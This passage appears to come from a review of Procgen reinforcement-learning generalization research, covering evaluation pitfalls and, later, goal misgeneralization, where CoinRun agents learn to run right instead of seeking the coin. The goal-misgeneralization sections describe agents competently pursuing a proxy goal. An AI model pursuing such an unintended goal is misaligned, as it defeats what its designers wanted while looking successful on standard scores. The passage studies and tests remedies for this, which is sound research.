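A small gap can be just as misleading. Keshari's CoinRun agents averaged 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on new ones, a gap of only 0.02, because they missed the coin in more than 40% of episodes on both. In Raileanu and Fergus's results, PPO agents trained for the full 25 million steps had a larger gap, 0.8, but reached the coin in 86% of new levels. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes agents trained with methods that generate new levels as the agent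 learns. These agents did well on the generated levels but poorly on both the original training set and the test set, so their gap was also small. The paper proposes a second measure, the over-generalisation gap, which compares an agent's performance on the levels it practised with its performance on the original training set.

Kirk and colleagues argue for reporting the gap anyway. A user might prefer an algorithm with a lower test return if its gap is much smaller, because its performance after deployment should stay closer to what the user saw in training. This is reasonable for someone who needs predictable performance, but an agent that fails in both training and deployment is also predictable, so the argument only helps in choosing between agents that are already good enough.

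### How far above chance the agents were

The next table gives Keshari's results for all eight games at 8 million steps. "Sampled" means the agent drew each action at random using its policy's probabilities, and "likeliest" means it always took the most probable action. All returns are for held-out levels.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Likeliest | Gap, sampled | Gap, likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
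| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

With sampled actions, five of the eight games were clearly above the floor. BigFish and BossFight were probably above it too, but the two network designs performed so differently on those games that six runs weren't enough to be sure.

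In Heist, the agents solved about 29% of new levels, while random play solved about 32%. The 95% interval for the difference in return runs from −0.86 to +0.31, so the agents may have been slightly better or slightly worse than random play. At 25 million steps they had clearly learned to solve their training levels, but their return on held-out levels was still indistinguishable from that of random play.

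This affects the standard baseline. Raileanu and Fergus report held-out returns in Heist of 2.5 for PPO and 3.5 for IDAAC. IDAAC's return is only about a third of a point above Keshari's floor, even though it scores 140 on the PPO-normalized scale. The floor has a standard error of 0.24 and comes from 100 particular levels, so PPO and IDAAC may be no better than chance in Heist. ExpGen's return of 7.4 is far above the floor, so this doubt doesn't apply to it.

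Random play also shows whether one set of levels is easier than the other. In Heist, the random agent scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. This gap of 0.39 is a quarter of the trained agents' gap at 8 million steps, although the random agent had learned nothing. With only 384 episodes on each set, a difference of this size could easily be chance, which is a reason to measure the random agent's score on both sets and to use more levels.

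Beating random play is a low bar, however. The blind agents used to set Rmin scored about 5 in CoinRun and 1.5 in Dodgeball. Keshari's agents scored well above random play in both games, but they barely beat the blind agents in CoinRun and did worse than them in Dodgeball. Scoring above random play is therefore evidence that an agent learned something that works on new levels, but this could be as simple as a habit of moving right.

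### Sampled actions and likeliest actions

Sampling from a policy and always taking its likeliest action lead to nearly the same behaviour when the top action has a probability of 0.95, but to very different behaviour when that probability is 0.3. In Miner, sampling gave a return five times the random floor, while always taking the likeliest action gave a return below the floor in all six runs. In FruitBot, taking the likeliest action did better in every run, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

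The choice also changes the gap. In Heist, the gap falls from 1.54 to 0.71 when the agents take the most likely action. The 0.71 is the difference between returns of 1.16 and 0.45, both far below random play, so the smaller gap does not indicate better generalization.

An agent that always takes its most likely action can get stuck. If it walks into a wall and nothing else changes, it sees the same image and walks into the wall again. An agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else. Ghosh and colleagues use the same kind of failure to argue for partly random policies.

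Keshari also considered whether duplicate actions were the cause. Several of the 15 actions do the same thing, and in Miner three of them move left. If the policy gives each of those three a probability of 0.2 and gives "up" 0.25, the total probability of moving left is 0.6, but the most likely single action is "up". To test this explanation, Keshari added together the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most likely. The returns in Miner and Heist did not improve, so getting stuck is the more plausible cause. The test is imperfect, because the same change lowered the StarPilot return from 17.89 to 14.70, which suggests that some of the grouped actions weren't equivalent.

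Duplicate actions also distort entropy, which a researcher might use to judge whether training has converged. About two thirds of the Miner policy's entropy was spread over actions with identical effects. Its total entropy was 77% of the maximum, which could be misread as a sign that it had hardly learned to prefer any action.

Team Gamma met the same problem in the 2020 NeurIPS competition. Its agent got stuck when it always took the most likely action, but died early on unfamiliar levels when it sampled actions. Mohanty and colleagues report that the team compromised by lowering the policy's temperature, which makes likely actions more likely without making them certain. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. The team's scores improved in every game. If a comparison doesn't state the action rule used in testing, readers can mistake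 a gain from that rule for a gain from the training method.

### What twelve codebases do

To find out which rule researchers use, Keshari read the published code of twelve Procgen projects, including those for RAD, UCB-DrAC, DAAC, prioritized level replay and Impoola. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents in those tests. Nine inherit this rule from a default setting or from the training code, without choosing it explicitly in the test code. The other two, UCB-DrAC and Impoola, set it deliberately. The twelfth project, phasic policy gradient, has no held-out test in its code.

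This mostly supports the comparisons in the literature, because sampling actions evaluates the policy that PPO trained, and these projects use the same rule on training and held-out levels. But they sample by default rather than by deliberate choice, so there is a risk that someone will change the rule without noticing.

Keshari also found that six projects take their test scores from a running average during training. This average mixes scores from several versions of the policy, so it doesn't measure any single agent. It usually understates the final agent's performance if the policy is still improving, but Keshari didn't measure by how much. The audit covers code, not published numbers, and Keshari doesn't claim any published result is wrong.

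Keshari's agents were weak, with a mean normalized return of 0.19 on held-out levels, partly because they were trained without the usual reward scaling and with only 16 copies of the game. Better-trained agents may put more probability on their most likely action, so it would matter less whether they sample actions or always take the most likely one. But the choice still mattered in Heist at 25 million steps, where sampling scored 3.00 and taking the most likely action scored 0.92. The study also covers only one algorithm and half of the games, so its exact numbers shouldn't be applied to other methods. These limits don't affect the arithmetic of the gap or the need for a reference point.

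### Averages over 16 games

The PPO-normalized scores in most papers on remedies avoid the problems with subtraction but depend heavily on a few games. Raileanu and colleagues report a mean of 139.7 for UCB-DrAC and a median of only 118.5. Their per-game returns explain the difference:

| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | UCB-DrAC as % of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 4.7 | 276 |
| BigFish | 4.0 | 9.7 | 243 |
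| Plunder | 5.0 | 8.9 | 178 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.0 | 167 |
| StarPilot | 24.7 | 30.2 | 122 |
| FruitBot | 26.7 | 28.3 | 106 |
| CoinRun | 8.5 | 8.5 | 100 |

Dodgeball, BigFish, Plunder and Heist account for about three quarters of UCB-DrAC's total gain. Its average in the other twelve games is about 112. The first four games heavily influence the mean, but the median depends only on the games in the middle and would be the same if Dodgeball were at 150 instead of 276. These figures again use the corrected PPO return of 1.7 in Dodgeball.

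The large percentages come from dividing by small numbers. On the normalized scale of Cobbe and colleagues, UCB-DrAC gained 0.17 in Dodgeball, about twice its gain of 0.09 in StarPilot. On the PPO-normalized scale, its Dodgeball gain was eight times its StarPilot gain, 176 points compared with 22.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined such comparisons across several benchmarks. Researchers typically train 3 to 10 agents per game, and on a set of Atari games Agarwal and colleagues found that it took about 50 to 100 runs to pin down a median. Since few groups can afford that, they recommended ways to get more from a small number of runs:

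- **Min–max normalization.** On Procgen, use the fixed constants of Cobbe and colleagues instead of dividing by PPO's return.
- **Interquartile mean.** Pool the scores from all games and runs before averaging the middle half. With 16 games and 10 runs each, that is 80 of 160 scores.
- **Stratified bootstrap intervals.** Within each game, draw as many runs as there were, with replacement, and recompute the average. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
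- **Performance profiles.** Plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score, so that a few very good games can't hide many poor ones.
- **Probability of improvement.** For each game, find how often a run of one method beats a run of the other, counting ties as half, and average over the games.

The last measure changes a published ranking when applied to Procgen. UCB-DrAC's mean is 11.4 points above that of prioritized level replay, but Agarwal and colleagues put its chance of doing better in a randomly chosen game at only 40–50%. In the per-game returns that Raileanu and Fergus published, prioritized level replay is ahead in ten games and UCB-DrAC in five. However, UCB-DrAC scored 4.2 in Dodgeball to prioritized level replay's 1.8, and that difference alone adds more than 9 points to its lead in the mean, because returns are divided by PPO's score, which was only 1.6 in that game.

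These tools also have weaknesses. With three runs per game, the bootstrap intervals are too narrow. The probability of improvement doesn't reflect the size of each win. The interquartile mean tends to drop the lowest scores, which on Procgen often come from Heist and Dodgeball, so it can leave out the games where transfer fails completely. Papers that report it should also report per-game returns.

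### The 2020 competition

Differences in code, tuning and test levels also make it harder to compare papers. The 2020 NeurIPS competition removed many of these differences. The organizers trained every agent themselves, using the teams' code. Each training run was limited to 8 million steps and two hours on one GPU. The four secret games kept teams from tuning only to the public ones, and counted for half of the score in the second round. The organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions and retrained the ten best, using 200 levels for the generalization track and unlimited levels for the sample-efficiency track. Both tests used 1,000 randomly drawn levels.

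| Team | Base algorithm | 200 levels | Unlimited levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic policy gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 | 0.16 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 | 0.14 |
| Alpha | Not stated | 0.519 | 0.707 | 0.19 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.494 | 0.639 | 0.14 |
| Gamma | Phasic policy gradient | 0.490 | 0.723 | 0.23 |
| zero | Soft actor-critic | 0.470 | 0.643 | 0.17 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | PPO | 0.452 | 0.692 | 0.24 |
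| João Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 | 0.29 |
| Paseul | Not stated | 0.396 | 0.585 | 0.19 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and soft actor-critic | 0.369 | 0.692 | 0.32 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 | 0.17 |

The scores are mean normalized returns. Soft actor-critic, P3O and Reactor all reuse older experience, which PPO discards.

The ten finalists' rankings in the two tracks agreed only weakly. The rank correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With so few teams, this agreement could be due to chance.

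The last column compares separately trained agents on new levels, so it is not a generalization gap, but it misleads in the same way. Limiting the training levels lowered the baseline's score by only 0.17, less than it lowered most of the finalists' scores, because the baseline scored low even without the limit.

TRI won both tracks with the single-network version of phasic policy gradient. It also shifted images at random during the auxiliary phase, scaled the rewards and penalized the agent for doing nothing. Mohanty and colleagues describe Gamma as one of the top two teams in generalization, but it is fifth in their own ranking. MSRL came second with PPO, adding only a penalty on large weights, a bigger network and careful tuning. The team found no benefit from data augmentation. The fourth-placed entrant, ttom, also used PPO and gained most from a wider network and average pooling, which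 Impoola also used later.

MSRL's result casts doubt on PPO-normalized scores. MSRL scored 0.529 with PPO, while the organizers' PPO baseline, which followed the original Procgen paper, scored 0.200. The baseline may have scored lower partly because its settings suited longer training. Even so, tuning and network size made a larger difference than most published remedies do, so a new method needs a PPO baseline tuned as much as the method itself.

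The competition's two-hour limit penalized slow methods, so several teams dropped networks with memory or extra prediction tasks. The final score was also the best of three trials, which rewards luck. For normally distributed results, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A team that averages 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.04 can therefore expect a final score of 0.524, while a steadier team that averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01 can expect 0.508. The first team would usually win despite its lower average. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues advise against taking a maximum.

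### What a trustworthy comparison would report

A trustworthy comparison uses the agent from the end of each training run, not an average over training, and specifies how that agent picks actions. It includes training and held-out returns for every game, along with the returns from random play on both sets of levels and preferably those of a blind agent as a stricter baseline. Keshari notes that random-play returns take only minutes to measure.

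Procgen picks test levels at random unless the researcher supplies a seed, and the draw can change a conclusion. When Keshari compared the two network designs on new Heist levels, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good) was 0.028 on one draw of levels and 0.27 on another. Fixing the draw and choosing the statistical tests in advance keep a researcher from settling on whichever draw or test gives the better result.

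When averaging over games, the comparison would use min–max normalized returns with uncertainty intervals. It would also give every method the same tuning budget. If settings are chosen on held-out levels, the final test needs a further set of levels, because otherwise the reported score partly reflects luck on the levels used to choose them.

The entry for Heist at 25 million steps would report that, over 12 runs with sampled actions, agents scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out levels, compared with 3.54 and 3.15 for random play. The usual summary of this experiment gives only the gap between the agents' two scores, 3.94.

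## Would closing the gap reveal or prevent a wrong goal?

Suppose two CoinRun agents are equally good at avoiding saws and jumping chasms, but one always heads right and the other heads for the coin. Ordinary levels have the coin at the far right, so both agents average 9 on training levels and 9 on held-out levels, a generalization gap of 0. If the coin is instead placed at random, the agent that heads right gets it only by chance and averages, say, 3, while the agent that heads for the coin still averages 9. The gap doesn't measure this difference because the held-out levels have the coin in the same place as the training levels.

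Moving the coin in a few training levels hardly makes the wrong goal easier to detect from the scores. If 2% of the training levels have a moved coin, the walker's return is 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 3 = 8.88 on both the training levels and held-out levels from the same mixture, so the gap is still 0. Each CoinRun episode returns either 0 or 10, so a researcher would need about 5,000 episodes per agent to tell 8.88 from 9 with reasonable confidence. If every test level had a moved coin, the difference would be 6 points, and a few dozen episodes would be enough.

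### Counting outcomes as well as points

A low return on altered levels doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal, because the return also falls when the agent lacks skill. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which changing the contrast of CoinRun's images makes the agent incompetent. The table shows invented results for 100 levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Reaches the coin | Reaches the end without the coin | Dies or gets stuck earlier | Mean return |
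|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 90 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Seeker with distorted images | 30 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| Walker | 30 | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Less skilled walker | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2 |

The walker and the seeker with distorted images have the same return but fail for different reasons. How an episode ends doesn't always distinguish them either. A walker that has passed the coin keeps jumping against the end wall until time runs out, and an agent stuck at a ledge also runs out of time. To tell them apart, the researcher has to record where the agent got to.

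Capability failures and wrong-goal outcomes should also be counted in the same episodes. Langosco and colleagues (2022) measured capability failures on the training levels and wrong-goal outcomes on the altered ones, so the two rates together don't cover all the outcomes on either set of levels.

A test also has to allow for an agent reaching an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents heading for a yellow line in a small maze stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference for it. They measured skill separately, by episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while a random agent took about 96.

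The last two rows of the table show how reducing the gap could make an agent pursue a wrong goal more visibly and more often. If training turns the less skilled walker into the skilled one, its return rises from 2 to 3, but it also runs past the coin in 60 levels instead of 40. Abdel Sadek and colleagues raise this concern about advanced systems, whose greater skill in new situations could make outcomes worse if they pursue the wrong goal.

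### How the remedies would treat a proxy goal

Training on more levels is the only remedy that researchers have directly tested against a moved goal on Procgen. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, and the agents still ran past the coin. The predictions below for the other remedies are based on how each method works, not on measurements.

**Level-independent features.** These methods remove what varies between levels, but a proxy goal stays the same. In the two Ninja levels that Raileanu and Fergus use to explain their method, the backgrounds and lengths differ, but the goal always lies to the right. "Move right" is therefore the correct rule for both, and a perfectly level-independent policy could follow it. The bound that Garcin and colleagues proved on the generalization gap doesn't distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one either. An agent that moved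 right regardless of the image would need no information about the level, so the bound would guarantee it a gap of 0.

An information bottleneck might even make the problem worse. If moving right already earns the reward, encoding information about the coin adds almost nothing to the training return, so the penalty on information favors discarding that information.

**Data augmentation.** Cropping shifts the coin and the end wall together, so the agent can't learn from it which one matters. Covering random patches sometimes hides the coin, and DrAC's penalties then train the agent to act as if the coin were still visible. Flipping images makes sense in CoinRun only if training also swaps left and right in the actions. Always moving right would then fail in half of the images, but the agent could still learn to run to the end opposite its starting point.

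Colour changes are more likely to affect the goal, at least when colour helps identify it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained maze agents to find a yellow line, and the agents detected it through the red or green channel of the image. Random colours would make a single channel less reliable and might push agents toward recognizing the shape. That would correct the goal if the designer wanted agents to seek lines, but it would introduce a new failure if the designer wanted them to seek yellow objects.

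Even irrelevant backgrounds may influence which goal an agent learns. With textured backgrounds, most agents in that study preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures were not spread evenly over the colour channels. Augmentation that changes backgrounds could therefore change the goal, but it is hard to predict in which direction.

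**Separate training of policy and value.** In ordinary CoinRun, distance to the end wall predicts the return as well as distance to the coin does. Langosco and colleagues found that their critic gave high values near the wall whether or not a coin was visible. Phasic policy gradient would transfer such features to the policy. DAAC would not, but its policy would still learn from advantages that favour moving right. Neither method adds information about which goal is correct.

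More exploration of the training levels would show the agent many places without a coin, but never a coin in a different place. ExpGen starts exploring when its ten reward-seeking agents disagree. If all ten have learned to run to the corner of a maze, they agree, so ExpGen never starts exploring. Disagreement could still expose an ambiguous goal when chance differences in training lead agents to learn different goals, as happened with the green line and the yellow gem.

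**Regularization.** In a post on their original CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues report that dropout and L2 regularization both noticeably reduced the gap with 500 training levels, and that L2 had the larger effect. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularization penalizes large weights. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) added a penalty on complexity to PPO's policy network and improved results on unseen levels of Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper and StarPilot. A preference for simple policies could favour the proxy, since Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies partly because they are simpler. But it's hard to say in advance whether "go to the coin" or "go right past all obstacles" is simpler for a given network.

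Prioritized level replay is a partial exception to this pattern. If a few training levels have the coin away from the wall, the walker's critic will wrongly predict a reward at the wall in those levels. The method replays levels with large prediction errors, so it should return to those levels more often. It can't do this if every training level has its coin at the wall.

### The missing experiment

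No published study seems to have trained Procgen agents with data augmentation, phasic policy gradient, IDAAC or regularization and then tested them with the goal moved. Langosco and colleagues used PPO for all their Procgen experiments. Shah and colleagues used a different algorithm and a network with memory, but they weren't testing a remedy for the gap.

The experiment would take fairly little compute. At about three hours per agent on the easy setting, training 20 CoinRun agents for each of five methods would take about 300 hours on one GPU, or somewhat more for slower methods. The altered games are public in the procgenAISC package, which adds them to Procgen as extra settings. The test would need an invisible-coin baseline and separate counts of deaths and missed coins, because agents trained on only 200 levels often fail for lack of skill.

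It would also need more training runs than is usual on Procgen. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 has an unusual goal, a study with ten runs has only a 2% chance of including one.

### Inferring a second reward

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to repair the goal directly. They used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, which looks for more than one explanation of the rewards an agent has received. It worked like this:

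1. The agent trained on ordinary CoinRun and learned which situations brought a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two possible reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right end, and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
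4. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at one typical image for each reward function and picked the correct one.
5. The agent with the human's choice trained for 100,000 more steps on altered levels, using the chosen reward function instead of the game's own reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested each type of agent on 50,000 altered levels. The baseline moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking, regardless of what was on the screen.

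| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent gets the coin in 59% of altered levels, barely more often than the baseline agent, which can't see. Its return on those levels can therefore make it look more successful than it is. When Armstrong and colleagues watched the agents, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall even though the coin was visible behind the agent, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

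ACE's gains are far too large to be due to the choice of test levels. Practice alone is also unlikely to explain them, because the extra training was only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps. But Armstrong and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, and others can't easily check the method because it is proprietary. The best agent also missed 28% of the coins. Without separate counts, we can't tell how many of those misses were deaths and how many came from a goal that was still wrong.

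The method depends on information that the standard agent never had. Images from the altered levels showed that the coin is not always at the right end, and a human then chose which of the two was the goal. The prudent agent improved even without that choice, because pursuing both possible goals includes going for the coin.

### Asking a mentor

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let an agent ask for help without changing its goal. They trained one PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and another, the expert, on levels where the coin had been moved. The first agent then played 1,000 altered levels. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose that step's action.

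The researchers first had the agent ask for help whenever its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. All five measures of uncertainty they tried raised the return, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked at the right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. It may not have been uncertain there, since the best action it had learned was still to move right.

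Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on images from ordinary levels, so that the agent would ask for help when a scene looked unfamiliar. This worked only slightly better than the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. A detector that used the agent's internal features did better, but the requests it triggered had no apparent connection with the coin.

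At the same number of requests, asking the expert at random clearly beat the uncertainty measures and about matched the anomaly detectors. Random requests also come early in a level, when the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. So the improvement with uncertainty measures shows that an expert's actions are useful, but not that the agent can tell when it needs them.

To see what was possible, the researchers trained two helpers on the altered levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method:

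- The helper that saw the game's images asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it.
- The helper that saw only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it. It mostly asked near ledges, where many of the moved coins lay.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That would be a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on those features, and methods that discard unneeded information could make such omissions more common. The evidence is indirect, though, because the second helper may have ignored a weak coin signal when asking for help near ledges worked well enough. Langosco and colleagues' agent reached visible coins more often than invisible ones, so at least some agents retain some information about the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the features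 would be a more direct test.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues change which levels the agent trains on. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return, so if 9 is the best possible, the walker has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 6 on levels with moved coins. When only 2% of levels have a moved coin, those 6 points lower the average return by just 0.12, but an adversary that looks for the highest regret would give the walker only levels with moved coins. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. Training for average return has no such guarantee when revealing levels are rare. In three grid worlds modelled on the Procgen experiments, average-return training needed about 10% revealing levels to learn the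 right goal in two games and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. One of these methods was a variant of prioritized level replay, so this is the closest thing to a test of a Procgen remedy against a proxy goal. However, the adversary needs access to revealing levels, correct rewards on them and a good estimate of the best possible return. In the keys-and-chests game, poor estimates made one regret-based method do worse than average-return training.

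### Goals that the training levels leave open

Researchers who work on the generalization gap can fairly reply that Procgen was never meant to test this. Kirk and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 survey that when a benchmark builds levels from seeds, researchers can choose only how many seeds to train on. To measure the effect of a single factor, such as the position of the coin, they have to either label the generated levels or modify the generator. Langosco and colleagues did the latter. The survey recommends benchmarks that generate some parts of each level and let researchers control others, such as MiniHack, where researchers can also specify a whole level.

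Kirk and colleagues also distinguish tests by how far they go beyond training. Suppose an agent trains with various strengths of gravity at normal friction, and with various levels of friction at normal gravity. Changing both at once within those ranges tests whether the agent can handle new combinations of familiar values. Using stronger gravity than any in training tests extrapolation, which is harder. Moving the coin tests extrapolation from a single value, because the coin is always at the right end in training. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to get such cases right without prior knowledge, suitable built-in preferences or further learning after deployment.

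The objection that ordinary CoinRun leaves the goal open also means that the remedies can't be blamed when an agent learns the wrong goal. Another designer could have wanted the agent to reach the end of the level and put the coin there as decoration. The training levels and rewards could have been identical, but the coin-seeking agent would then have the wrong goal. Passing the moved-coin test therefore shows that an agent's built-in preferences match the designer's wishes, not that it learns better from evidence.

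The objection is weaker when training does contain evidence about the goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size between agents. Going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. Here, a better method could in principle have made better use of the data.

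Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning rules that hold across varied environments might help. This differs from ignoring whatever varies between levels. For example, if the coin is at the wall in one group of levels and elsewhere in another, only the coin predicts the reward in both groups. The approach needs at least one group of levels in which the proxy fails, and ordinary CoinRun has none.

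It may be unreasonable to expect a remedy to find the right goal from ordinary CoinRun levels, but that doesn't make the gap a good check on an agent's goal, because the walker's gap is still 0.

### Altered levels in recent Procgen research

The safety researchers have borrowed a good deal from mainstream generalization research. Langosco and colleagues took their games, network and training algorithm from it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted level replay. Robert Kirk, the survey's lead author, commented on drafts of the first paper and discussed the second with its team.

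Much less has travelled the other way. When Xie and Zhang discussed earlier work on generalization in 2025, they covered overfitting, augmentation, randomized simulations and adversarial learning. The main Procgen results in three papers from 2026 come from the ordinary generator:

- The study of simplicity penalties used 500 training levels and a separate set of unseen levels.
- *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* used 200 training levels and unseen test levels.
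- *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports final returns on the 200 training levels themselves, so those figures don't measure generalization of either kind.

Keshari ran no test on altered levels and cites the survey by Kirk and colleagues but not the work on goal misgeneralization, despite examining what the gap measures more closely than most. Comparing the walker with the random floor wouldn't expose it either, because its return of 9 on ordinary levels is far above the 3.3 that Keshari measured for random play in CoinRun.

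An exception is *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which discusses the distinction between capability failures and wrong goals, although that wasn't its starting point. It concerns agents that propose a target and then plan how to reach it. The paper argues that better estimates of which targets are reachable would reduce both kinds of failure, because the agent could reject bad targets. That should help with impossible targets, such as the keys displayed in the inventory in the altered Heist game, but not in CoinRun, where the agent can reach the end of the level.

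*YRC-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for agents that can ask an expert for help, and it includes Procgen games. Its novice trains on the training environments and its expert on the test environments, much as in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. While researchers develop a rule for when to ask, the benchmark uses a weakened novice, with half the usual PPO training, to imitate the drop in performance at test time. This may be a poor imitation of an agent with a proxy goal. An agent with half the training is likely to be clumsier at pursuing the same goal, so a rule developed with it could detect a lack of skill but miss a competent agent heading for the wrong place.
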